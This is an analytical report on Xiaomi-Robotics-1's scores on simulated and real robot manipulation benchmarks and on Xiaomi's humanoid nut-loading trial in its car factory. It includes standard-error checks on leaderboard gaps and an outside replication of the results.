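Xiaomi released Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 5 August, which allowed outsiders to run it. For *Improving Fine-Grained Manipulation through Demonstration Expansion and Execution Design* (2026), a team fine-tuned a separate copy for each of five tasks in MetaFine, a benchmark for precise handling. The copies scored 85.55% overall, against 43.01% for π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They scored above 99% on three tasks and near 65% on the other two. The team had also worked on its demonstrations and on how the robot carries out the network's predictions, so the gap is not due to the choice of model alone. The results do show that people outside Xiaomi can adapt the network to new tasks.

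RoboDojo allows a more direct comparison of models on real robots. Its real-world part has 18 tasks, including hanging up mugs, inserting a charger and capping a pen, spread over three types of two-armed robot. On the 3 July leaderboard in *RoboDojo* (2026), Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had a success rate of 3.9%. That rate placed it fourth in the real-robot ranking in *XPolicyLab* (2026), an August paper on shared software for such tests.

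The 12.8% for π0.5 comes from the same 18 tasks. The scores for individual tasks go up in steps of ten points, which is consistent with ten attempts at each. If so, π0.5 succeeded in 23 of 180 attempts and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 in seven, a difference of about three standard errors. π0.5 was therefore probably the stronger of the two models compared with Xiaomi-Robotics-1, and Xiaomi-Robotics-1's lead over it is the more informative result.

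Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is not among the six models in the real-robot table that Wang and colleagues published in September. Their own model, OpenWAM-α, came first with 24.4%, and in November Li and colleagues reported 33.9% for SLA. π0.5, the model that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 beat in Xiaomi's own test, scored only 12.8% on these robots, so Xiaomi-Robotics-1 would now have to score well above that for its result to be good.

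## Simulated kitchens: RoboCasa and RoboCasa365

Two of the four simulated benchmarks Xiaomi used, RoboCasa and RoboCasa365, come from the University of Texas at Austin and share a simulator. RoboCasa tests single skills, such as opening a drawer. RoboCasa365 adds tasks with up to 15 steps, and about a third of its test tasks do not appear in the training demonstrations.

### Single skills in RoboCasa

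In *RoboCasa*, Nasiriany, Maddukuri and colleagues (2024) combined ten floor plans with twelve styles, from Scandinavian to rustic, to make 120 virtual kitchens. They stocked them with about 2,500 objects and working appliances, so a burner comes on when the robot turns its knob. They also wrote 25 "atomic" tasks, each of which needs one of eight basic skills, such as twisting knobs or pressing buttons. The benchmark now in common use has 24 such tasks for a single robot arm.

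Four people recorded 50 demonstrations of each atomic task by steering the simulated arm with a 3D mouse. That was too little data for most tasks, so the team generated more with MimicGen, a program that cuts a demonstration into segments, each centred on one object, and adapts them to a new scene. Xiaomi trained its model on the benchmark's official set of 300 synthetic demonstrations, presumably per task. The model is tested on the same tasks it was trained on, but with new objects and in five kitchens, two of them in styles missing from the training data.

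With 100 attempts at each task, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded 74.5% of the time. Xiaomi lists World2Act, a model from March 2026, in second place with 72.6%, and π0.5 further down with 62.1%. If World2Act also made 2,400 attempts, the standard error of the gap between the top two is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.745\times 0.255}{2400}+\frac{0.726\times 0.274}{2400}}\approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 points. The lead of 1.9 points amounts to about 46 extra successes in 2,400 attempts and is only one and a half times its standard error. Two equally good models would end up at least this far apart about 14% of the time.

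The formula slightly overstates the error because both models are tested on the same 24 tasks equally often, so neither can get an easier mix by chance. However, it leaves out the variation between training runs.

RoboCasa also has no official leaderboard, according to GINIGEN-AI's unofficial *RoboCasa Kitchen Leaderboard*. Developers therefore copy competitors' scores from papers that may have followed different rules. For example, Xiaomi lists its own score alongside Cosmos Policy's 67.1%, which GINIGEN-AI notes was achieved with only 50 demonstrations. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is clearly among the best models on this benchmark, but its first place is uncertain.

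### Fifty tasks in RoboCasa365

The larger benchmark, *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026), has 50 new floor plans modelled on American homes for sale on the property site Zillow. Each can be combined with 50 styles, making 2,500 kitchens. The robot is now an arm on a wheeled base, with three cameras. The model must supply twelve numbers twenty times a second, seven for the arm and gripper and five mainly for moving the base and torso. An attempt succeeds only if the robot finishes the whole task within a time limit.

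Developers train their models on 100 human demonstrations of each of 300 tasks, about 400 hours in all. They may start with a model already trained on other data, as Xiaomi did. The test has 50 tasks in three groups.

| Group | Tasks | In the training demonstrations? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-skill | 18 | Yes | Turn off a named burner |
| Seen multi-step | 16 | Yes | Put the kettle on a burner and turn the burner on |
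| Unseen multi-step | 16 | No | Take a strawberry from the fridge and put it on a pancake |

The unseen tasks combine familiar skills in new ways. The official demonstrations include opening fridges and moving food but not garnishing a pancake, so a model trained on them has to infer the sequence of steps for that task from the instruction.

However, Nasiriany and colleagues run this test in the same 2,500 kitchens as the training demonstrations, although Xiaomi describes RoboCasa365 as a test of unseen scene and object configurations. The objects do vary. According to *Auriga Technical Report* (StellarEdge AI Technical Team, 2026), all official leaderboard entries, including Xiaomi's, use the training kitchens for the test. With 30,000 demonstrations, each kitchen appears in the training data about twelve times on average, though usually with a different task.

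In early tests by Nasiriany and colleagues, π0.5 trained on the official demonstrations succeeded in 39.6% of attempts at single-skill tasks, 7.1% of attempts at multi-step tasks seen in training and 1.2% of attempts at unseen multi-step tasks. The best model they tested, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, averaged 20.0% over the 50 tasks.

### Where the lead came from

In July 2026, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 took first place on the RoboCasa365 leaderboard from a model called ABot-M0.6. The groups differ in size, so the overall score is a weighted average:

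$$\frac{18\times 80.2+16\times 57.1+16\times 32.1}{50}=57.4$$

The same weights show how much each group added to Xiaomi's lead.

| Group | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | ABot-M0.6 | Gap | Contribution to overall lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-skill | 80.2% | 79.4% | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Seen multi-step | 57.1% | 48.3% | 8.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Unseen multi-step | 32.1% | 7.9% | 24.2 points | 7.7 points |
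| All 50 tasks | 57.4% | 46.6% | 10.8 points | 10.8 points |

The unseen tasks make up about a third of the test but account for 71% of Xiaomi's lead. The two models perform almost equally on single skills, but Xiaomi's is much better at combining them in an order that nobody has demonstrated.

Chance can't explain the gap on the unseen multi-step tasks. The standard procedure is 30 attempts per task, or 480 for each multi-step group. With that many attempts, Xiaomi's model would have completed about 154 in the unseen group and ABot-M0.6 about 38, a gap nearly ten times its standard error. The 0.8-point gap on single skills is about a third of its standard error.

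ABot-M0.6 was unusually weak on unseen tasks for a model with such a high overall score. Qwen-RobotManip averaged only 35.9% but scored 14.9% on unseen tasks, the best result in Xiaomi's comparison apart from Xiaomi's own. Xiaomi's lead over Qwen-RobotManip on these tasks is still large, at 17 points.

Pre-training is a plausible reason for the difference. People in the 100,000 hours of recordings did hundreds of kinds of jobs, so the network had been trained on far more combinations of movements than the benchmark's demonstrations contain. But Xiaomi published results for a version without this pre-training only for the household jobs, not for RoboCasa365, so the effect of the recordings on the benchmark score cannot be separated from that of the network or the later training. As with the fine-tuning tasks, some of the recordings may show people doing the "unseen" tasks in real life.

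### 57.4% or 57.6%

The overall score differs between versions of Xiaomi's technical report. The copy on Xiaomi's website gives 57.6% in both the abstract and the introduction. On Hugging Face, the abstract gives 57.6%, but Xiaomi's announcement on the same page gives 57.4%.

The group scores show that, of the two figures, 57.4% is correct. Each score is rounded to one decimal place, so it is off by at most 0.05 points, and the true weighted average must lie between 57.36% and 57.47%. Taking a plain average of the three groups by mistake would give 56.5%, so that doesn't explain the 57.6% either. The results table, the project page and the leaderboard all have 57.4%. The 57.6% is probably a typing error or a leftover from an earlier run. Over 1,500 attempts, the two figures differ by three successes, which is too few to matter in judging the model.

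### Relative and absolute gains

On its project page, Xiaomi presents its lead on RoboCasa365 as a gain of 23.2%. This is a relative gain, the difference between the two scores divided by the lower one:

$$\frac{57.4-46.6}{46.6}=0.232$$

The absolute gain is the difference between the two scores, 10.8 percentage points. In 1,000 attempts, ABot-M0.6 would succeed about 466 times and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 about 574 times. The extra 108 successes are 10.8% of all attempts and 23.2% of ABot-M0.6's successes. Someone who mistook the 23.2% relative gain for an absolute one would expect Xiaomi's model to score 69.8%.

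Relative gains look larger when the starting score is low. On the unseen tasks, the rise from 7.9% to 32.1% is a relative gain of more than 300%, although the robot still fails about two attempts in three. On RoboCasa, where both scores are above 70%, the relative gain is only 2.6%. The RoboCasa365 result can also be measured by failures, which fell by about a fifth, from 53.4% of attempts to 42.6%.

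### The open release and an outside test

The open release of 5 August covers post-training, deployment and the benchmark tests, but TechNode does not list pre-training as part of the release. Outsiders can therefore check the benchmark scores and adapt the model, but they would need their own recordings to repeat the pre-training.

The most useful outside check so far is *Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by researchers mostly in Hong Kong and Shenzhen. They ran Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 200 RoboCasa365 scenes covering all 50 tasks, and it succeeded in 115, or 57.5%, compared with the 57.4% Xiaomi reported. The standard error is 3.5 points, so such a close match is partly luck, but the result makes it unlikely that Xiaomi's score was greatly inflated.

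The team also ran other models on a smaller set of 50 scenes, one per task. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 completed 30 of them, RLDX-1 completed 20 and π0.5 completed 8. The order matches Xiaomi's comparison, and here one outside group ran all three models.

Shen and colleagues also examined 193 failed attempts from an earlier run of Xiaomi's model. They estimate that 53% of its failures were physical, such as a failed grasp, and another 43% were wrong decisions, in which the robot chose the wrong object (24%) or lost track of the steps (19%). For example, when asked to turn on the rear-left burner, it turned the front-left knob. When asked to put two pieces of broccoli in a pot and stir, it started stirring while one piece was still on the counter.

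Errors like these suggest that a model with better general reasoning could help. The team tested this with a "harness", software that lets one model supervise another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the camera images to check progress about every eight seconds of simulated time. If the robot got stuck or went for the wrong object, GPT-6 Astra first reworded the instruction. If that failed, it could write a short program to move the arm, then return control to Xiaomi's model. In one scene, the robot had to fetch a tool for peeling a cucumber but picked up a knife, even after GPT-6 Astra had reworded the instruction to specify the green-handled peeler. GPT-6 Astra then wrote a program that moved the gripper to the peeler, and Xiaomi's model finished the task.

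Supervision raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. Of the 85 attempts that had failed without it, 37 succeeded with it, but 11 of the 115 that had succeeded now failed. Multi-step tasks accounted for 23 of the 26 net additional successes. Xiaomi's network was the same in both runs, so it evidently had the motor skills for many tasks that it failed without supervision.

### The standings in late 2026

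By 3 October, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had fallen to second on the leaderboard, according to a snapshot in *Axiom-0* (2026), a paper on a competing model. Paimon-0 led with 58.1%, and Phasor-m7 was third with 56.8%. With 1,500 attempts per model, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 1.8 points, so the top three were effectively tied. The fourth-place model was more than eight points behind them.

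| System | Single-skill | Seen multi-step | Unseen multi-step | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 80.2% | 57.1% | 32.1% | 57.4% |
| Paimon-0 | 79.3% | 55.8% | 36.7% | 58.1% |
| Phasor-m7 | 78.7% | 57.4% | 31.5% | 56.8% |
| Axiom-0 | 86.2% | 60.1% | 37.6% | 62.3% |
| Auriga | 92.2% | 67.5% | 57.5% | 73.2% |

*Axiom-0*'s developers measured its 62.3% success rate themselves, over 2,500 attempts. Its lead over Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is about three standard errors. The organisers check some results. For example, RoboCasa's maintainer re-ran an entry for *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) with 30 attempts per task.

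Models with similar results on single skills can differ widely on unseen tasks. The model in *ZimaBlue*, a September 2026 paper, succeeded in 78.1% of single-skill attempts, close to Xiaomi's 80.2%, but in only 16.5% of attempts at unseen multi-step tasks, about half of Xiaomi's rate.

Some higher scores come from a different test. *Riemann-1.0* (August 2026) reports 62.6% for a model that had extra training on demonstrations of the 50 test tasks, including the 16 that leaderboard models never see in training. Similar training raised GR00T N1.5's score on those 16 tasks from 4.4% to 42.1%, measured in new kitchens, after Nasiriany and colleagues gave it further data, including 500 demonstrations of each task. The 62.6% therefore doesn't show that Riemann-1.0 is better than Xiaomi's model.

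The largest improvements in the autumn came from systems built around general-purpose models. By November, the top leaderboard entry was HexaShell, in which a vision-language model controls the robot by writing code, without a trained robot model. Shen and colleagues report that it scored 59.3% without task-specific help and 85.6% with a page of notes on each of the 50 tasks. The developers drew those notes from earlier runs, so the 85.6% measures performance after practice. Without the notes, HexaShell was about level with Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which had trained on 30,000 demonstrations from the simulator.

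*EmbodiedRSI* (2026) describes a system that keeps its robot model fixed and uses trial runs to improve the code and skills around it. The system scored 77.0% overall and 71.3% on the unseen tasks, more than double Xiaomi's 32.1%. Auriga, a system from the StellarEdge AI Technical Team, scored 73.2% without trial runs on the test tasks or a trained robot model. That score comes from only 250 attempts, but they took place in kitchens outside the training set, which are probably harder for models like Xiaomi's that learn from demonstrations.

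Auriga relies on the simulator being paused while its model measures the scene and previews each movement, so slow computation doesn't hurt its results. In a real kitchen, a pan would keep heating while the robot calculated where to put its gripper.

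## Simulated tests of language, precision and memory: VLABench and RoboDojo

The other two simulated benchmarks test abilities that matter less in RoboCasa's kitchens. VLABench, from Fudan University in Shanghai, varies the wording of instructions and the appearance of objects. RoboDojo, from a group of universities that includes Berkeley, Tsinghua and Hong Kong, adds precise work with two arms and tasks that require remembering what the cameras showed earlier. In Xiaomi's comparisons, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest average success rate on both, 59.1% on VLABench and 13.93% on RoboDojo.

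### Ten tasks under five conditions

*VLABench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets tasks in which the robot has to work out part of the request, whereas many robot benchmarks spell out exactly what to do. In one task, the instruction refers to the national flower of the Netherlands, and the robot has to pick out a tulip. In another, someone hints in conversation at wanting a cold cola, and the robot should fetch one from the fridge. The benchmark has 100 tasks and more than 2,000 objects.

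Xiaomi used ten of the 100 tasks. It trained the model on 500 demonstrations of each, all from familiar conditions, and then tested every task on five tracks:

- Familiar conditions: the scenes and objects resemble those in the demonstrations.
- New categories: the objects are of kinds that the demonstrations did not include. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model that has trained on apples, bananas, pears and oranges has to pick up kiwis or mangos.
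- Common sense: the instruction relies on general knowledge, as with the tulip.
- Indirect instructions: the request is only implied.
- New textures: the surfaces look different from those in the demonstrations.

The model made 50 attempts at each task on each track. That is 500 attempts per track and 2,500 in all.

| Track | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | ERVLA | π0.5 | Lead over ERVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
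| Familiar conditions | 75.6% | 69.7% | 65.4% | 5.9 points |
| New categories | 53.0% | 47.0% | 38.2% | 6.0 points |
| Common sense | 48.4% | 44.0% | 43.9% | 4.4 points |
| Indirect instructions | 55.8% | 58.0% | 48.2% | −2.2 points |
| New textures | 62.6% | 47.4% | 44.9% | 15.2 points |
| Average | 59.1% | 53.2% | 48.1% | 5.9 points |

The runner-up, ERVLA, is also partly Xiaomi's work. It comes from *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation*, a June 2026 paper by researchers from Xiaomi and several universities, who did the work at Xiaomi's robotics division. π0.5 is the best non-Xiaomi model with a published success rate in the comparison, 11 points behind Xiaomi-Robotics-1.

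### Mostly a lead on textures

The five tracks count equally, so the texture track accounts for about half of the lead over ERVLA. The lead on the other four tracks together is 3.5 points.

With 500 attempts per model, the standard error of a gap on one track is about 3 points. The texture gap is nearly five times that, so it is very unlikely to be luck. The gaps under familiar conditions and on new categories are about twice their standard errors, and the common-sense gap is only 1.4 times its standard error. ERVLA's 2.2-point lead on indirect instructions is smaller than its standard error, so the two models may well be equally good there. These calculations are approximate because ERVLA's team must have counted or averaged attempts somewhat differently. Exactly 500 attempts would give a score in steps of 0.2 points, which rules out ERVLA's 69.7%.

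All three models scored lower on new textures than under familiar conditions. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 lost 13 points, π0.5 lost 21 and ERVLA lost 22. One likely reason for the smaller drop is the variety of the UMI data, which must include many materials and kinds of lighting. Xiaomi has not published a VLABench result for a version without pre-training on this data, which would test the explanation.

### Understanding the request and carrying it out

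VLABench also has a progress score, which Zhang and colleagues define as

$$PS = 0.2\,\frac{n}{N} + 0.8\,\frac{m}{M}$$

Here $n$ is the number of objects and containers the robot chose correctly, out of $N$, and $m$ is the number of steps it completed, out of $M$. Suppose a task has two steps, picking up an orange and placing it in a basket. A robot that chooses the orange and the basket correctly but drops the orange on the way earns $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5$, or 60%. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 averaged 70.3% and ERVLA 65.9%.

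A third measure, the intention score, reflects how well the model understood the instruction, according to Xiaomi. It helps distinguish misunderstood requests, such as reaching for a lemon when asked for a kiwi, from handling failures, such as dropping the kiwi.

On this measure, ERVLA averaged 70.4, slightly ahead of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 at 69.9. ERVLA led under familiar conditions (84.2 to 79.8) and on indirect instructions (73.8 to 70.2), while Xiaomi-Robotics-1 led on textures (74.8 to 70.6). The two models tied on new categories. On common sense, π0.5 scored 60.0, ahead of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (58.2) and ERVLA (57.2).

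The newer model's lead therefore seems to come from better handling rather than better understanding. Its average success rate is 11 points below its intention score, while ERVLA's is 17 points below. The pattern is the same on the texture track, where the newer model leads by 4.2 points in intention but 15.2 in success. Unfamiliar surfaces apparently hindered ERVLA more in completing the task than in identifying the right object.

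Xiaomi-Robotics-1 scores lowest on the common sense track on all three measures. The low intention score suggests that it often failed to identify which object to take, a problem that better grasping would not fix.

### Written reasoning as a training aid

For VLABench, Xiaomi used a training method from ERVLA. The network learned to produce both the movements in each demonstration and a chain of thought, which is a written account of the reasoning behind them.

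*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* gives an example from another benchmark, in which the robot has to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. The text in the example states the goal and lists six steps, from approaching the stove knob to placing the pot. It then names the current step, gives the reason for it and describes the next movement as "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open". It also gives image coordinates for the visible objects and the gripper's future path.

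The network practises writing this text only half of the time. Leaving out the weights on the different parts, the error that training tries to reduce is

$$L = L_{\text{movement}} + b\,L_{\text{text}}$$

where $b$ is 1 for a random half of the training examples and 0 for the rest. The network therefore also learns to move without writing anything first, and this is how ERVLA runs in tests. Writing takes time, and an error in the text can spoil the movement that follows. When the ERVLA team tried a design that wrote the text before every movement, pre-training on four additional collections of robot data lowered its success rate under familiar conditions by 3.6 points.

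In another of the team's experiments, describing the next movement helped more than stating the goal. A simple model without any written reasoning succeeded in 19.0% of VLABench attempts. Adding only the goal lowered that rate by 1.2 points, adding only the description of the next movement raised it by 4.1, and adding the full text raised it by 8.2. The goal mostly repeats the instruction, whereas a description such as "move left 4 cm" connects the instruction to something the arm has to do.

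Removing the written reasoning from the finished ERVLA's training cut its VLABench success rate from 53.2% to 40.9%. This 12-point drop is twice Xiaomi-Robotics-1's lead over ERVLA and slightly more than its lead over π0.5. Xiaomi has not published a score for Xiaomi-Robotics-1 trained without written reasoning, so some of the model's lead over outside models may come from that reasoning rather than from the 100,000 hours of recordings.

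The comparison with ERVLA is more informative about the effect of training data. Both models were trained with this text, start from a version of Qwen3-VL, and generate movements by flow matching. ERVLA was pre-trained on about 2,600 hours of robot recordings, a small fraction of what Xiaomi-Robotics-1 used. The 5.9-point gap roughly indicates how much the extra data helped on these ten tasks, though the two networks may also differ in size.

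### RoboDojo's 42 tasks

In RoboDojo's simulated part, two robot arms stand 60 centimetres apart at a table. Its 42 tasks cover five abilities:

- Generalisation (12 tasks): the robot does a familiar job in ordinary scenes and in altered ones, with different lighting, backgrounds and objects and up to 25 pieces of clutter on the table. In one task, it puts two slices of bread in a toaster and presses the lever.
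- Precision (8 tasks): small errors ruin the attempt, as when the robot inserts tubes into narrow holes.
- Long tasks (8 tasks): the robot completes a series of dependent steps, such as sorting many objects into the right places and passing some of them from one arm to the other.
- Memory (6 tasks): the right action depends on something that is no longer visible.
- Open instructions (8 tasks): the robot does a job for which it has no demonstrations. In one, it completes a sum by choosing the missing number or operator from tiles on the table.

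Developers get 100 demonstrations of each of the 34 tasks outside the open group, plus 100 recordings of simple pick-and-place movements in varied scenes. Together these last less than 21 hours. As in Xiaomi's fine-tuning test, the two measures are a success rate and a score that gives partial credit.

The overall result is a plain average of the five abilities. For Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the success rate is

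$$\frac{17.00+18.83+23.67+6.56+3.58}{5}=13.93$$

Each of the six memory tasks therefore counts twice as much as each of the twelve generalisation tasks.

| Ability | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, score | Xiaomi-Robotics-1, success | Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, success | Human experts, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 23.55 | 17.00% | 8.39% | 87.83% |
| Precision | 26.69 | 18.83% | 8.00% | 64.00% |
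| Long tasks | 38.39 | 23.67% | 14.92% | 74.25% |
| Memory | 7.81 | 6.56% | 12.11% | 74.33% |
| Open instructions | 3.94 | 3.58% | 0.58% | 79.75% |
| Average | 20.07 | 13.93% | 8.80% | 76.03% |

The previous leader was Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, a model from June 2026, with an average score of 13.07. On the project page, Xiaomi lists its lead in success rate as 58.3%. This is a relative gain; the absolute gap is 5.13 percentage points.

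The gap is too large to be due to chance. The standard procedure is three training runs with 50 attempts per task each, or 6,300 attempts in all, and Xiaomi's percentages fit those numbers exactly. With that many attempts, the standard error of the gap is about 0.6 points, and the lead is roughly nine times that. The improvement on Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which succeeded in 4.18% of attempts, is even larger.

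Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also came first in four of the five abilities, and its precision result was well above the previous best, 12.00% for a model called X-VLA. The precision result is useful evidence because Xiaomi's own phone-packing test, which also involved precise two-armed work, had only ten attempts per model.

Half of the attempts behind the generalisation result take place in standard scenes and half in altered ones, where earlier models did far worse. *RoboDojo* reports that Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA's score fell from 21.98 to 1.57 and π0.5's from 20.92 to 5.82. Xiaomi's results table gives only a combined score for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, 23.55. A model could reach that with about 47 points in standard scenes and none in altered ones, so the score does not show how well the model handles clutter.

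### A robot without a record of the past

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 came first in every ability except memory. Its design explains the exception, because the network receives the current camera images but no earlier ones. If two situations look the same now, it cannot treat them differently, even if different events led to them. Xiaomi confirms that it supplied no past images in this test.

In one memory task, a red, a green and a blue block lie on the table in random order. The robot puts a cover over each block and then has to lift the covers off in the order red, green, blue. If the covers are alike, the images look the same wherever the red block is once all the covers are on. A robot without memory has a one-in-three chance of uncovering red first and then a one-in-two chance of uncovering green, so even with perfect handling it would succeed in only one attempt in six.

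Counting is difficult for the same reason. In another task, the robot reads two number cards, presses each of two red buttons the corresponding number of times, and then presses a blue button to confirm. The table looks much the same after two presses as after three, so the current images do not show whether the robot should stop. Pressing the blue button too early ends the attempt.

Many household jobs don't have this problem because the robot can see what has been done, such as whether a shoe is on the floor or in the cabinet. The robot needs memory when it has to find something it put in a closed drawer or keep track of which cupboards it has already checked.

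Adding past images would probably help but not be enough by itself. EventVLA, another model on the leaderboard, stores important moments from earlier in the task, yet it succeeded in only 4.78% of memory attempts, a lower rate than Xiaomi-Robotics-1's. According to *RoboDojo*, many of its failures came from poor handling or from doing the wrong step, even when it had the necessary information. The best model, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, succeeded in 12.11% of attempts, compared with 74.33% for human experts.

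Xiaomi acknowledges that its model trails Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA on memory, but writes that it "still significantly outperforms all other models". That claim is too strong, because EventVLA, which is missing from Xiaomi's table, trails Xiaomi's model by only 1.8 points in success rate, about 1.6 times the standard error.

### First place with 86% failures

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranked first on the July RoboDojo leaderboard, although it failed in about 86% of its attempts. The ranking only compares models with one another, and a machine that completes one task in seven would be too unreliable to be of much practical use.

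The tasks are hard but possible. Three experts controlled the simulated arms through virtual-reality equipment and succeeded in 76% of attempts, under the same time limits as the models. Each expert had more than 1,000 hours of practice and had helped build the data set, so an ordinary person would probably do worse. The success rate of Xiaomi's model was less than a fifth of the experts' rate.

Part of the explanation is that the models have little data to learn from. Each task has 100 demonstrations averaging about 21 seconds, or roughly 35 minutes in total. In Xiaomi's own fine-tuning test, which used different tasks and robots, the model had about nine hours per task, some fifteen times as much, and succeeded in 75% of attempts. RoboDojo's time limits also leave little room for a second try. For most tasks, the limit is 1.2 times the length within which 90% of the demonstrations finish.

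If a success earns the full 100 points, failed attempts in RoboDojo averaged only about 7, so most were far from succeeding. The average was about 19 in the long tasks, which have more steps to get credit for, and less than 1 with open instructions. In Xiaomi's fine-tuning test, the model had completed about 60% of the task on average when it failed. The two scoring systems differ, but the robot usually went wrong much earlier in RoboDojo.

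Open instructions were by far the hardest part of RoboDojo. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 3.58% of attempts, or about 43 of 1,200, more than double the previous best of 1.67%, set by π0.5. It did much better on the unseen tasks in RoboCasa365 (32.1%) and on VLABench's indirect instructions (55.8%). The training data probably explains much of the difference. RoboCasa365 provides demonstrations of 300 tasks, whose skills a model can recombine, while RoboDojo provides demonstrations of 34. On VLABench, the wording is new but the ten tasks are familiar. A claim that the model "follows language instructions" can therefore refer to very different levels of ability.

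### Real robots and the standings in late 2026

Xiaomi's technical report gives no result for RoboDojo's real-robot tasks, and the simulated result is a poor substitute. The real tasks differ from the simulated ones, and *RoboDojo* describes the simulated and real-robot rankings as only partly aligned. One model, InternVLA-A1, came 17th of 30 in simulation but second of ten on real robots.

The benchmark's organisers prohibit tuning a model to the published test scenes, and they also run each entry on hidden scenes. Under the July rules, they counted a result as verified only if the developer released the weights of the model that produced it. Xiaomi announced its score about three weeks before it released the weights, so the result could not have met that condition at first.

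In October, *GreenWAM* (2026) reported a RoboDojo score of 16.12 and a success rate of 10.49% for a new model trained on the official demonstrations. The model would have ranked second in July, ahead of Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, but its success rate is 3.4 percentage points lower than that of Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Xiaomi's score was therefore still competitive in the autumn, although other models may have passed it by then.

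On VLABench, Xiaomi-Robotics-1's 59.1% was the highest success rate among the six models Xiaomi compared in July. Second was ERVLA, another Xiaomi model. The comparison does not cover models from later in the year.

By November, RoboDojo's leaderboard also included general-purpose language models, such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, which the organisers had tested as robot controllers. Controlling a robot is difficult for a language model without special training. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to do this, the model succeeded in one of 540 attempts before training, stacking three blocks in an altered scene.

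## Loading nuts in the car factory: from 90.2% to 98%

In Xiaomi's electric-car factory in Beijing, humanoid robots load nuts into position for a machine that tightens them, though headlines often say the robots install the nuts. The job is much narrower than anything in these benchmarks, because the same kind of part has to go in the same two places every time, but the robots have to work at the speed of a production line.

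### From the feeder to the car floor

The station is in the die-casting workshop, according to Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Factory for Auto Assembly*, which summarises a report from the car-industry site CnEVPost. The parts arriving there are large cast sections of the car's floor. The nuts are self-tapping, which means that they cut their own thread as a machine screws them in. The work has four steps:

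1. An automatic feeder supplies the nuts.
2. The robot grasps a nut.
3. The robot places the nut on the pin of a positioning fixture.
4. A slide table and automatic tightening equipment fasten the nuts to the floor section.

The station has a fixture on each side, and Xiaomi's success rate is for both sides together. A cycle in which only one nut sits properly presumably counts as a failure.

The 76-second cycle describes the whole factory, which at its fastest turns out a car every 76 seconds. In *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, Parolari (2026) corrects headlines that suggested a robot was building a car in that time. The robot only has to avoid holding up the line. It may have less than 76 seconds for its own work, because the slide table and the tightening equipment also need time, unless they work while the robot fetches the next nut.

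### Why the nut is hard to place

The inside of the nut has splines, a ring of ridges that must line up with the pin. If the nut had twelve evenly spaced ridges, for example, it would fit in twelve orientations, 30 degrees apart. The robot would never need to turn it by more than 15 degrees, but it would have to work out how far and in which direction.

The robot's hand has to go to a different position each time, because the nut never sits in its fingers in quite the same way. If an ordinary industrial arm repeated a fixed movement, its hand would reach the same point every time, but the nut's position would vary.

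The pin is also magnetic and pulls on the nut. The pull grows quickly as the nut gets close, so it is strongest when alignment matters most.

Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi’s Tactile‑Enabled Robot Graduates from Lab to Automotive Assembly Line*, a digest of the company's March post, describes the typical failures. Sometimes the splines jam and the nut goes only partway on, the nut fits the pin poorly, or the robot misses the pin altogether. A poorly seated nut is the hardest of these to deal with because it can look much like a properly seated one.

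The robot can sometimes recover from a bad approach. Xiaomi's pictures of successful placements, reproduced by ChinaEVHome, show the nut going straight on in some cases, while in others the robot turns it, shifts it sideways or makes a second correction.

### Three hours in March

In the trial Xiaomi announced on 2 March 2026, the robots worked at the station continuously for three hours. They loaded both sides correctly 90.2% of the time and kept within the 76-second cycle. Robotics and Automation News (2026), which drew on the company's blog post, reported that two humanoids took part. Xiaomi's picture of the trial also shows two robots, each with its own performance figures, so one probably worked on each side.

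If the two sides failed independently, each with success rate $s$, then both would succeed with probability $s^2$, and

$$s=\sqrt{0.902}\approx 0.95$$

Each side would then have worked about 95% of the time. If both sides tended to fail at once, for instance because of a bad batch of nuts, each side's success rate would be lower, but not below 90.2%.

Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, told CNBC at a trade show in Barcelona that the biggest challenge in the trial was keeping up with the line, and that the two robots could do it. According to TechRepublic, he also said that they "weren't doing an official job, more like the interns". The same article reports that the robots completed about 90% of their assigned work, including moving materials. But Xiaomi's post gives the 90.2% figure for the nut station alone, so it doesn't measure how well the robots moved materials.

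Lei Jun, the chief executive, also called the work an internship. He wrote in an article on the messaging service WeChat that the robots might still look "clumsy", according to *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories* (Zhang and Xing, 2026).

Xiaomi had been testing robots on the production line since 2025, according to *雷军晒小米机器人工厂"实习"视频* (钟, 2026), a report on the Chinese site IT168. Some of the easier improvements may therefore have come before the first published figure of 90.2%.

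### About 14 failures in 142 cycles

Xiaomi gave the length of the March run but not the number of attempts. An estimate is possible if each robot made one attempt per cycle and each cycle took exactly 76 seconds:

$$\frac{3\times 3600}{76}\approx 142$$

A failure rate of 9.8% over 142 cycles comes to about 14 failures. No whole number of successes in 142 cycles rounds to 90.2%, but 129 successes in 143 cycles does, and that run would have lasted just over three hours. The estimate is therefore consistent with the published rate. The true number could differ if the line ran more slowly at times or if Xiaomi counted attempts differently.

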